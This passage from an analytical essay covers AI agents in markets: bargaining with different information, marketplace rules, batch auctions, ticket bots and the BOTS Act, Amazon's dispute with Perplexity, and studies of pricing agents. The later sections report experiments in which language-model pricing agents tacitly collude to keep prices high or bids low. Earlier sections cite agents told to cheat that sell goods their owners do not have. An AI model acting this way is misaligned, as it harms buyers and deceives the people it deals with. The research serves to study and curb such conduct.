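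Agents can do harm with accurate information too. A buyer's agent needs to know that its owner would pay up to $80 for the bike, but a seller's agent that knows this will ask for nearly $80. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, varied how much ten recent models knew about the other side. For bargaining over a single item they used a score that rewards both reaching a deal and dividing the gain evenly:

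score = 4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²

Here *v* is the most the buyer would pay, *c* is the least the seller would accept, and *p* is the agreed price. A bike sold for $60 scores 1, one sold for $75 scores 0.44, and no deal scores 0. In negotiations of up to six messages, Grok 4.7 scored 0.71 when the agents were told only whether a worthwhile price existed, but 0.17 when they were told each other's exact limits. With the same added information, GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 0.71 to 0.83.

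In double auctions, knowing everyone's exact values often prevented trade. If both sides know the limits for the bike, the seller may ask $75 while the buyer bids $45, and the sale fails because neither gets a second try. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when agents knew only the ranking of everyone's values, but 64.1% when they knew the exact values. Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. But when agents swapped several kinds of goods, Claude Sonnet 5 did better with exact values, achieving 86% of the possible gains instead of 72%.

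### Rules for the marketplace

Researchers have tested few of the obvious remedies in a working market. The table lists the evidence for each remedy and, separately, what a designer would still have to assume.

| Rule | Tested so far | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Collect offers for a fixed time | Making agents read their messages before ordering rescued some failed group orders | Agents will compare offers that arrive together |
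| Randomise the order of offers | Balancing the order removed the lean towards the first option from pooled results | Sellers will compete on price and quality instead of speed |
| Limit and rank search results | In simulation, agents did best with three well-matched results | A real search engine can find the right three |
| Hide each side's exact limits | Simulated auctions worked better for several models, and some other trades worked worse | The benefit carries over to real customers |
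| Audit results by model | Project Deal detected gaps of about $2.50 per item | Platforms will look for gaps and correct them |
| Set a minimum standard of agent | Only the gaps between models | A minimum will reduce people's losses |

An example shows how the first three rules interact. Three restaurants offer the same meal for $12, $11 and $9, and reply after one, three and ten seconds respectively. An agent that accepts the first offer pays $12. If the marketplace holds all offers for 15 seconds and then shows them together, an agent that compares them pays $9.

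If the marketplace lists offers in random order, an agent that still takes the top offer pays $10.67 on average. Randomising is fair to the restaurants, since each gets a third of these customers and none gains by replying faster, but it recovers less than half of the buyer's $3 loss. If the marketplace puts the cheapest suitable offer first, the same agent pays $9. The marketplace should therefore rank the offers that meet every requirement by total price, and randomise only between equally good offers. It should also not sell the top position, because agents that favour the first offer would make that position extremely valuable.

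Paliskara and colleagues ran the closest test of an offer window, using simulated teams that also ordered food together. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the orders did. A marketplace would have to fit the length of its window to its sellers, since 15 seconds would shut out anyone who types their own replies. Offers have to stay valid until the window closes, and sellers shouldn't see one another's offers before then, because that could help them coordinate prices. Some financial exchanges use a related method, batch auctions, to stop the fastest trader from always winning.

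Limiting search results also has a drawback, because a new restaurant with no record may never appear if agents see only three businesses. The marketplace could reserve one of the three places for a random choice among newer businesses that meet the request, and let an agent ask for more results when none is suitable. The simulation's three-result lists came from researchers who knew each customer's exact needs. A real platform has only the request, so the agent should state which extras are required and which are only preferred.

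A marketplace that knows both sides' limits could tell the agents only whether a deal is possible. It would have to let each side state its limit only once, because a buyer's agent could otherwise try $60, then $50, then $39, and learn from the answers that the seller's limit is between $39 and $50. Since the effect differs between models, the operator should test this rule on the agents its customers use.

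Two simple rules would address many of the failures in BazaarBench. The first is for the platform to reserve an item automatically when a seller accepts an offer, which BazaarBench's platform didn't do. This would stop a seller from promising the same listing to two buyers, though not from listing the same item twice. Wang and colleagues didn't test this rule. The second is for buyers who meet the seller to inspect the item and refuse it if it is missing or worse than described. Wang and colleagues calculated that if buyers did this, agents told to exploit others would have earned $18.18 a week, compared with $17.65 for agents with ordinary instructions, so cheating would have gained them little. Goods sent by post would still need another safeguard, such as delayed payment.

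### Auditing agents and setting a minimum

An audit of how different models perform has to compare similar negotiations. If customers with cheap agents pay more for bikes, they may be buying different bikes. A marketplace can avoid this problem by rerunning a random sample of finished negotiations in simulation with the models swapped, as Anthropic did across its parallel markets. For each model, it would then report the price paid and received for the same item, how often deals failed, and how often the agent exceeded its owner's limit.

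Judging by the precision of Anthropic's estimates, a marketplace would need about 6,000 deals to reliably detect a difference as small as $1 per item. That is roughly eight times as many as Anthropic's four markets produced together. A large platform has that many in a day, but a local one might need to pool its records with others. Publishing the results would also help customers, who can't tell from their own purchases how good their agent is.

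The marketplace could then offer a default agent to everyone whose own agent falls below a minimum standard. In the bike example, the standard might be that an agent with an $80 limit gets the price below $65 on average against the strongest model in common use. Testing against other weak agents would show little. The standard would have to rise as the best models improve, because the other side's agents will improve too.

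A default agent supplied by the marketplace also has a conflict of interest. A platform that earns a commission on each sale benefits when the price is high or the deal closes quickly, and the buyer may want neither. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the other side. Buyers could at least choose an agent from a company that earns nothing from the sale.

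The standard should cover conduct as well as skill, because an agent can score well on price by selling things its owner doesn't have. An operator could test candidate agents in a market like BazaarBench under ordinary instructions, under deadlines and under instructions to cheat, and reject those that fail too often. The operator would have to repeat the test for every new version, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were almost equally reliable under ordinary instructions but differed widely when told to cheat.

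## Keeping scarce goods within reach of people who buy without an agent

A minimum standard for agents doesn't help a fan who tries to buy a concert ticket online after software has taken them all in the first few seconds. The software can do this without bargaining well, because it acts faster than a person or because one owner runs it under hundreds of names. It can take limited-edition trainers and driving test appointments in the same way. Financial exchanges have had speed races for longer, and economists have measured what those races cost.

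### How continuous trading rewards speed

Most stock exchanges trade continuously. They keep an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices, and process each message as soon as it arrives. Suppose a market maker, a firm that always offers both to buy and to sell, has 100 shares on offer at $10.01. News then raises the value of a share to $10.10. The market maker tries to cancel its offer while nine other firms try to accept it. If all ten are equally fast, the market maker's cancellation arrives first only one time in ten. Otherwise it sells at the old price and loses 9 cents a share.

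All ten firms saw the same news, so the winner's only advantage was speed. The market maker covers such losses by widening the gap between the prices at which it buys and sells, so ordinary investors pay more to trade, even though they weren't competing on speed.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that track the same share index. Whenever one price moved first, a fast firm could buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. The median opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the typical profit on each one hardly changed. Spending on speed changed which firms made that profit but did not reduce it. One company, for example, had spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

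### Frequent batch auctions, step by step

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges hold an auction many times a second instead of trading continuously:

1. The exchange divides the day into short intervals, for example of a tenth of a second.
2. During an interval, traders send in orders, which they can change or withdraw. Nobody else sees them.
3. At the end, the exchange finds the price at which supply meets demand, and everyone who trades does so at that price.
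4. If too many orders compete at exactly that price, those left over from earlier intervals go first. Among orders from the same interval, the time of arrival doesn't count.
5. The exchange publishes the result, and unfilled orders stay in for the next auction unless their owners withdraw them.

Suppose the news arrives and the market maker fails to withdraw its offer of 100 shares at $10.01. A pension fund also offers 100 shares at $10.08 or more. One trading firm bids $10.10 for 100 shares, and two others bid $10.09 for 100 each.

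| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.01 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| $10.08 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| $10.09 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| $10.10 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

At $10.08, buyers still want more shares than are for sale, so the price rises to $10.09. Above that, two of the three buyers drop out. The market maker sells at $10.09 and loses 1 cent a share instead of 9 because the firms that wanted its shares had to outbid one another.

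Being faster rarely helps now. A firm that can react a tenth of a millisecond sooner than the rest gains only when news arrives in a particular tenth of a millisecond near the end of the interval. With intervals of 100 milliseconds, that happens with one piece of news in a thousand.

### What speed races cost, and the objections to batching

Ordinary trading records omit the traders who lost a race, so for *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill obtained the London Stock Exchange's messages from 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. They found about one race a minute for each of the largest companies' shares. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

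A single race was worth only about half the smallest step by which a price can move. Together the races acted like a tax of about 0.005% on trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimate that ending them would cut investors' trading costs by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from one exchange in one year, so it is rough.

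Critics of batching object that investors would have to wait and would not know the exact price in advance, but a tenth of a second is a small delay for a pension fund, and an investor can set a limit price. A more serious problem is that shares trade on many exchanges at once. If only one exchange adopts batching, its latest price may be out of date while prices on the others keep moving, and traders may go elsewhere. Batching would also remove much of the value of the fast connections and data that exchanges sell. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that exchanges are therefore unlikely to adopt batching unless regulators push them.

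Batching helps people indirectly, by making it cheaper for market makers to offer them good prices. It still doesn't let them compete with software directly, since nobody can read the news and type an order in a tenth of a second. A person buying a concert ticket needs a window of hours or days.

### Purchase limits, lotteries and resale

The simplest protection is a limit on how many items each person may buy, but sellers usually enforce it per account. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2026 that the ticket broker Elite Events used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to a Metallica concert with a limit of six. That is an average of fewer than four tickets per account, so every account could have stayed within the limit. Using many accounts defeats compute quotas in the same way.

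Ticket sellers look for accounts that share a payment card, phone number or internet address. The FTC's 2025 complaint against another broker, Key Investment Group, alleges that the firm got round these checks with thousands of card numbers, disguised internet addresses and SIM boxes, which receive the codes sent to many phone numbers. Stricter checks can turn away honest buyers. Flatmates who share an internet connection may look like one person, and someone without a bank card or mobile phone may not be able to buy.

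A lottery removes the advantage of speed. If a seller accepts entries for two days and then draws winners at random, a nurse who registers after a night shift has the same chance as software that registers in the first second. The drawbacks are that people have to wait for the result and that a devoted fan has no better chance than someone mildly curious. A clinic offering appointments would need to sort patients by urgency first and draw lots only among similar cases, so that a suspected cancer doesn't compete with a mild cough.

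More entries still win more tickets. Suppose 4,000 fans enter once each for 1,000 tickets, and a reseller can make $100 on every ticket. The reseller keeps adding accounts until the next one would cost more than it is likely to earn. With *n* accounts, the reseller can expect

1,000 × *n* / (4,000 + *n*) tickets

| Cost of each account | Accounts the reseller opens | Tickets for the reseller | Tickets for the 4,000 fans |
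|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 6,000 | 600 | 400 |
| $16 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| $25 or more | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Identity checks therefore only have to make an extra account cost resellers more than it earns, which is harder when they can reuse the account for the next concert.

The seller can also make resale less profitable. If it blocks transfers until the day of the show, and this cuts the reseller's profit from $100 to $16 a ticket, even a $4 account isn't worth opening. Resellers can respond by selling the whole account, or by taking payment now and promising to transfer the ticket later. The block also hurts fans who fall ill or want to give a ticket to a friend. The seller can help them by taking tickets back at the original price and drawing a new winner.

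Appointments are usually booked under a name, but a reseller may book one under an invented name, find a customer, then cancel and immediately rebook the slot in the customer's name. To stop this, the booking office can offer cancelled slots to a waiting list or release them after a random delay. A patient who needs urgent care may then wait longer for a slot that is already free.

### Proving that an account belongs to a distinct person

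*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to count people without collecting their names. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person without an existing credential, then gives them one. The person's phone can then prove to a ticket seller that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. The seller sees a code that stays the same if the person tries to enter twice, but another shop sees a different code, so the two can't combine their records.

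A credential's owner can hand it to an agent, so it doesn't show that a person is at the keyboard. That is acceptable if the aim is one entry per person, but owners can also rent their credentials out. Elite Events allegedly employed hundreds of people to buy tickets, and each could have qualified for a genuine credential. Still, renting 1,000 people's credentials would cost more than inventing 1,000 email addresses.

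Requiring credentials mainly burdens people who struggle to prove who they are, such as refugees without papers or people whose eyes or fingerprints a scanner can't read. A badly designed system may let the issuer learn where people use their credentials. Someone who loses a phone the night before a lottery closes needs a quick replacement credential that doesn't allow a second entry. A seller could reserve some box office tickets for people without credentials, but resellers can pay people to queue there, and fans who live far away can't use it.

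### The BOTS Act and its enforcement

The US Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 prohibits bypassing the technical measures that ticket issuers use to enforce posted purchase limits or the order in which people may buy. It also prohibits selling tickets obtained this way if the seller took part or should have known. The law applies only to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it does not protect someone trying to buy a games console or book a driving test.

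In April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland let the case against Key Investment Group proceed and held that the Act covers purchases made by hand as well as by bots, according to The Daily Record's *Taylor Swift Eras ticket markup case* (2026). The Act seems to allow a fan's agent to buy two tickets if it respects the ticket limit and the queue, but the agent would probably break the law if it got past a barrier that keeps the queue in order.

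Enforcement began slowly. The FTC brought its first case under the Act in 2021, against three groups that had resold tickets for an estimated $26.1 million. They agreed to $31.6 million in fines but had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest, as The Verge Today's *Ftc ticket scalping bots act first fine* reports. The FTC brought no other case until after a presidential order in March 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (2026).

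Key Investment Group had allegedly bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in just over a year, for nearly $57 million. It replied that Ticketmaster had known of and approved its methods since at least 2018, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company’s bid*. The judge did not decide whether this was true. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states also sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, accusing them of working with resellers. Ticketmaster argued that the Act applies only to resellers, according to Godoy's *Ticketmaster seeks to end US FTC's ticket resale case* (2026). In February 2026 the judge tentatively refused to dismiss that case.

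Elite Events settled in July 2026 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) sets a penalty of $10,758,000 but suspends all but $300,000, again because the defendants couldn't pay more. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that Elite had allegedly acquired more than 100,000 tickets since July 2022, so it paid less than $3 a ticket. At the Metallica concert, it bought tickets for $50 to $270 and resold them for $100 to $400. A fine that small won't deter a broker who can expect that markup. The order's bans may do more, since they stop the owners from using any automated software to buy tickets or asking other people to buy for them.

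### Amazon and Perplexity

A shop may want to keep agents out for reasons other than scarcity. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in Amazon's store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

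In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, but an appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, suspended the order within days and cancelled it on 4 August. The decision depends on how Perplexity's browser, Comet, works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's own computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The judges concluded that the person using Comet was accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool, so Perplexity had probably not broken the hacking laws.

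McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court did not consider whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and that it noted Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on that article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue the shoppers. He also points to a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied brokers with ticket-buying software, and suggests that Amazon might likewise succeed under other legal theories.

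On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta. A shop can therefore still block agents by technical means, even where hacking laws don't help it.

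### Whether shops should exclude agents

Amazon argues that a business should be able to decide whether to deal with an outside agent, just as a restaurant can decide whether to appear in a delivery app. It objects that Muse, Meta's agent, doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta replies that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. These objections are mostly about protecting accounts and Amazon's control of its shop, and have little to do with shoppers who lose a scarce item to somebody else's agent.

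Perplexity says Amazon wants to suppress a rival that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and several allies supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). They note that Amazon's assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon, while Perplexity's Comet can compare prices across shops. They also cite an estimate that undermining air fare comparison services cost travellers $7.3 billion a year.

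EFF also warns that a shop with a legal veto over browsing tools could forbid screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. Its brief mentions journalists who used software posing as an ordinary customer to show that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. A ban on automated visitors would make such investigations harder and take help away from people who don't have time to compare products themselves. The Ninth Circuit gave some weight to such concerns, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

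The case for banning agents to protect people who buy without one is strongest when a sale goes to whoever clicks first. Even then, a ban mostly stops agents that identify themselves, while resellers disguise theirs. A ticket lottery with one entry per person protects fans who type slowly and still lets a blind fan enter through an agent. If a shop has plenty of kettles, an agent's purchase doesn't stop the next customer from buying one, so a ban would need another justification, such as preventing fraud or server overload.

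A shop could accept agents that identify themselves, count their purchases towards the limit of whoever they buy for, and slow down any that send too many requests. But an agent that identifies itself is also easier to block, so companies like Perplexity have little reason to identify their agents unless the shop gives up some of its freedom to refuse them. A regulator could require agents to identify themselves and large shops to admit those that follow the same limits as everyone else.

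## How pricing agents reach prices above the competitive level

Sellers have agents too, and if the pricing agents of competing shops all keep prices high, even a shopper with an excellent agent overpays because there is no cheaper offer to find. The extra money goes from buyers to the owners of the pricing agents, so pricing agents affect who gets what, as a queue for compute does.

Tacit collusion means sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or message between them. Pricing agents can do this if they see one another's prices and have a reason not to undercut them.

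### When a high price holds

Suppose two online shops sell similar phone cases, which cost them $1 each. A shop that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells

10 − 2*p* + *r* cases a day

If the rival charges *r* dollars, the shop earns the most that day by charging 3 + *r*/4 dollars. When both shops do this, they settle at $4, the competitive price. A single owner of both shops would charge $5.50.

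| This shop's price | Rival's price | Cases this shop sells | This shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $4.00 | 6 | $18.00 |
| $5.50 | $5.50 | 4.5 | $20.25 |
| $4.00 | $5.50 | 7.5 | $22.50 |
| $5.50 | $4.00 | 3 | $13.50 |

At $5.50 the two shops that own the agents gain a total of $4.50 a day, but buyers lose $15.75, or $3.50 for every dollar the shops gain. Buyers pay $1.50 more than the competitive price for each of the 9 cases they still buy. They also go without 3 other cases, which together were worth $2.25 more to them than they would have cost at the competitive price. The shops gain much less than buyers lose because they no longer earn $3 on each of those 3 cases.

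Either shop could earn $22.50 for a day by cutting its price to $4 while the other stays at $5.50. Suppose the rival responds the next day by charging $4 for good. The shop that cut its price has gained $2.25 once, and from then on it earns $2.25 a day less than before. If it values each day's profit at δ times the previous day's, it does better to keep the high price when

20.25 / (1 − δ) ≥ 22.5 + 18δ / (1 − δ)

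This is true if δ is at least (22.5 − 20.25) / (22.5 − 18) = 0.5. High prices therefore hold if both shops value tomorrow's profit at least half as much as today's. This calculation considers only a cut to $4. The most profitable cut, to about $4.38, would raise the threshold to 0.53.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends a model of this kind to sellers who may miss a rival's price cut. If the rival notices only half of all cuts, the threshold in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.67. A lower price is easier to maintain, with a threshold of only 0.33 at $5.

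A firm that changes its prices daily is usually patient enough to sustain a high price. If it discounts future profit by 10% a year, it values tomorrow's profit at 99.97% of today's. It is harder for two sellers to reach the high price without talking, and for each to expect the other to punish a cut.

### Learning by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple software can manage both. They used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with one entry for every combination of a situation and a price. The situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged last round, and the entry estimates the total profit from charging a given price now and pricing well afterwards. After each round the software updates one entry. With the settings that Keppo and colleagues use, the rule is

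new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best entry in the new situation)

If the old entry is 300, the seller earns 20, and the highest entry in the new situation is 320, the new entry is 303.6. The software usually charges the price with the highest entry. Sometimes it tries a random price instead, but less often over time.

This program contains no reference to rivals, threats or cooperation, yet two copies of it learned to charge more than the competitive price. Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that they also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price, whereas the punishment in the phone case example was permanent.

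The main objection was that agents take far too long to learn these higher prices for it to matter in a real shop. When Keppo and colleagues trained Q-learning agents, they waited until the preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. At one price a day, that check alone would take 274 years, and at one price an hour more than 11. The table of situations an agent must learn also grows quickly. With five sellers, 20 possible prices and a memory of three rounds, there are 20¹⁵ situations, or about 33 billion billion. A firm could train its agent in a simulation, but its real rivals may behave differently, and competitors can exploit such software.

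Another objection is that collusive-looking prices in the experiments may come from too little exploration, as in work by den Boer and colleagues and by Abada and Lambin that Lee cites. If the software stops trying low prices before it has learned what they would earn, prices can stay high without any threat of punishment.

### Language models with a plain instruction

A language model needs no such training, because the text it learned from already includes a great deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices against each other for 300 rounds. They used Calvano and colleagues' market, where a unit costs $1, the competitive price for two sellers is $1.47, and a single owner of both would charge $1.92.

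Each round, the agent received up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, along with the plans and insights it had written the round before. It then wrote new plans and insights and chose a price. Its prompt included an instruction to maximise long-run profit, but no information about how demand worked or that the competitor was also software. The agents could not exchange messages.

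Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt. The first repeated that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged riskier experiments and pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. A seller could write either instruction without intending to collude. In 21 runs with the second version, the average price over the last 50 rounds was $1.69, or 15% above the competitive price. With the first version, prices were higher, sometimes above $1.92, and profits were close to what a single owner would earn.

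The second prompt's effect did not come from new information. Agents given the first prompt already answered yes 20 times out of 20 when Fish and colleagues asked them whether a lower price usually sells more. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit had almost no effect on prices. Agents given that sentence still charged $1.69 on average, and their plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often as those of agents without it.

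Agents with the first prompt wrote about avoiding price wars more often, and they also charged more. To find out whether the fear affected the price, Fish and colleagues tested it directly:

1. They took three sentences from the agents' own plans that warned against starting a price war.
2. They reset each run to an early round, replaced one agent's plan with one of these sentences and erased its insights.
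3. They let the agent choose a price, and compared it with the price in the original run.

Over 3,024 such tests, the implanted sentence raised the price by about 4 cents. Erasing the insights can't explain the increase, because prices fell by about 4 cents when the researchers erased them and implanted sentences about undercutting instead. Text expressing fear of price wars therefore does push prices up. But the tests covered only one round, so they can't show how much of the lasting gap of 22 cents or more such text explains. Only 239 of some 88,000 sentences in the plans mentioned a price war.

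The evidence of actual punishment is weaker. A price cut of 10 cents was associated with a cut by the rival in the next round of about 1 cent under the first prompt and 0.2 cents under the second. Fish and colleagues call this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, and the responses did last for several rounds. But a seller that undercuts its rival by 10 cents has little to fear from a response of 1 cent. If these agents avoided price cuts because they expected severe punishment, they probably overestimated how strongly their rivals would respond.

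The result also held with a different model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using a high reasoning setting and the first prompt. The average price was $1.79, 22% above the competitive price.

### More sellers and unequal agents

Keppo and colleagues ran a similar market with DeepSeek-R1, an open model, for up to 1,000 rounds. They stopped a run early if the agents' prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds. They prompted patient agents to value each round's profit at 95% of the previous round's, and impatient agents to ignore future profit. In the pair with unequal data, only one agent could see its rival's past prices.

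The paper measures every price against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price is lower with more sellers. Lee's figure for four sellers is $1.33, and the same demand formula gives $1.37 for three and $1.31 for five. The last column of the table uses these figures.

| Agents, patient unless stated | Average price | Rise reported in the paper | Rise over the competitive price for that many sellers |
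|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| Two, both impatient | $1.47 | 0% | 0% |
| Two, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| Two, unequal data | $1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| Three | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion fails to emerge with five sellers, and prices in those runs did not settle within 1,000 rounds. Buyers still overpaid by at least 15%, since the $1.51 figure averages the lowest final price from each run. Buyers fared worst with three sellers, whose $2.00 price is exactly what a single owner of all three would charge.

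Prices were lower when the paired agents differed in data or learning method, but a difference in model size hardly mattered. The agent without data could not detect a price cut, so in one typical run it stayed at $1.60 and did not follow when its rival tried a higher price. The rival then settled at $1.55 and took some of its customers. This fits the phone case example, in which a seller whose cuts go unnoticed needs more patience to keep the price high. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning agent they had already trained, prices ended only 2% above the competitive level, or 8% if the Q-learning agent went on learning. A model with 32 billion parameters paired with one with 14 billion took longer to settle, but the two still charged 21% above the competitive price.

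Fish and colleagues also mixed agents, giving one seller the first prompt and its competitor the second. Both papers found that mixed pairs still charge more than the competitive price, and Fish and colleagues found that the agent that charged less earned more. The papers differ on how much mixing helps buyers, largely because they mixed different things. The agents in Fish and colleagues' pairs ran on the same model, aimed for long-run profit and had the same data, so each still had a reason to keep prices up, which an agent that ignores the future lacks. Fish and colleagues also tried an instruction to prefer earlier profit, but this is much milder than ignoring the future because later profit still counts.

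How fragile the high prices are in Keppo and colleagues' study also depends on the model. When they repeated the main tests with GPT-5-mini, running each five times, two patient agents charged 57% above the competitive price. Agents with unequal patience charged 36% above it, and agents with unequal data charged 42% above it. The mixed pairs again charged less than the matched pair, but they charged more than two identical DeepSeek agents.

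Lee studied the effect of mixing models from different companies, using the cheapest models from four providers in a market with four sellers. The table shows the share of the extra profit available from full collusion that the sellers captured, over 20 runs of each kind. The competitive price is $1.33, and a single owner of all four sellers would charge $2.05.

| Sellers in the market | Share of extra profit captured | Average price |
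|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | $1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | $2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | $1.41 |

Markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive overall than markets with one model. Gemini agents always opened at $3.00 and came down only part of the way, and adding them to a market with Claude or DeepSeek raised profits above the average of the two unmixed markets. Gemini did the most to raise the price, but the sellers that priced just below it collected most of the gain. DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets, followed by Claude and then Gemini.

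In these markets, the GPT agents' prices drifted well above what a monopolist would charge. The agents' owners still earned less, on average, than they would have by competing.

Lee's data also cast doubt on punishment as the explanation for stable high prices. After round 30, Gemini agents lowered their price 22% of the time in the round after a rival newly undercut them, and Claude agents did so 18% of the time. A seller that cut its price to $1.50 while the other three stayed at $2.05 would have earned about 70% more that round. The agents seem to have missed this gain because they had stopped experimenting.

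*Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compares nine models and finds an even wider range. Two Claude Sonnet 4.5 sellers charged more than the competitive price in over 98% of rounds, while Llama-3.1 8B often sold below cost. With Qwen-2.5 14B, a prompt that stressed competition cut the share of rounds above the competitive price from 67% to 17%. No single percentage from these experiments can therefore represent AI pricing in general, and results for one model are weak evidence of how another will price.

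### Sellers that share one model

In the experiments so far, the language models did not learn from the prices they set. A provider might retrain its model on the results of those prices, and if two competitors use that model, both get advice from the same source. Cao and Hu (2026) analyse this case mathematically in *LLM Collusion*. One main quantity in their analysis is the language model's tendency to recommend a high price, which changes with retraining. The other is how closely its answers follow that tendency, which a firm increases by configuring the model to give consistent, reproducible answers.

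The phone case example shows why consistency can matter. Suppose the model recommends either $5.50 or $4, each half the time. If the two shops get their recommendations independently, a shop earns an average of $16.88 when it charges $5.50, because its rival undercuts it half the time, and $20.25 when it charges $4. Retraining on these results would favour the low price. If both shops always get the same recommendation, each earns $20.25 at the high price and $18 at the low price, so retraining would favour the high price. Neither shop has to expect punishment or even know that its rival uses the same model for this to happen.

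Cao and Hu prove that prices always become competitive in the long run if the model's consistency is below a critical level. Above that level, the model can end up recommending either high or low prices, depending on its initial tendency. If its answers follow the tendency perfectly, any starting point between the two extremes leads to full collusion. Retraining less often, on larger batches of results, makes a model that starts out favouring high prices more likely to keep doing so, because a few chance results can no longer tip it towards competition.

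This is a theory, and it depends on providers retraining their models on sellers' results. Fish and colleagues deliberately ruled that out by keeping their agents' queries out of the models' training. Still, the theory gives another reason to worry about a market where every seller buys pricing advice from one company, even if that company never shares any seller's data.

### Auctions and trading

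In an auction, bidders collude by keeping their bids low, so the seller earns less. Fish and colleagues tested this with two language-model bidders that valued an item equally and bid for it 300 times. The higher bidder won and paid its bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's value and leave the bidders no profit.

The wording of the prompt again affected profits. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, while those told that higher bids win more often made 0.6%. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* studies a different auction, in which a platform posts payouts and agents choose when to accept one. The agents coordinated without communicating when there were few bidders, and got better terms than competition would give them, but went back to competing when there were more.

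Low bids can also reduce what people receive from an auction. In the shared pool of 100 units of compute, competition among the fleet owners set the price at $0.80, and an equal division of the revenue gave each of the 84 principals about $0.95. If the four owners' agents all learned to bid only just above the direct users' $0.50, the fleets would still win every unit, but each principal would receive about $0.60. The direct users would lose more than a third of their compensation, and the low bids would be the only unusual thing in the auction's records.

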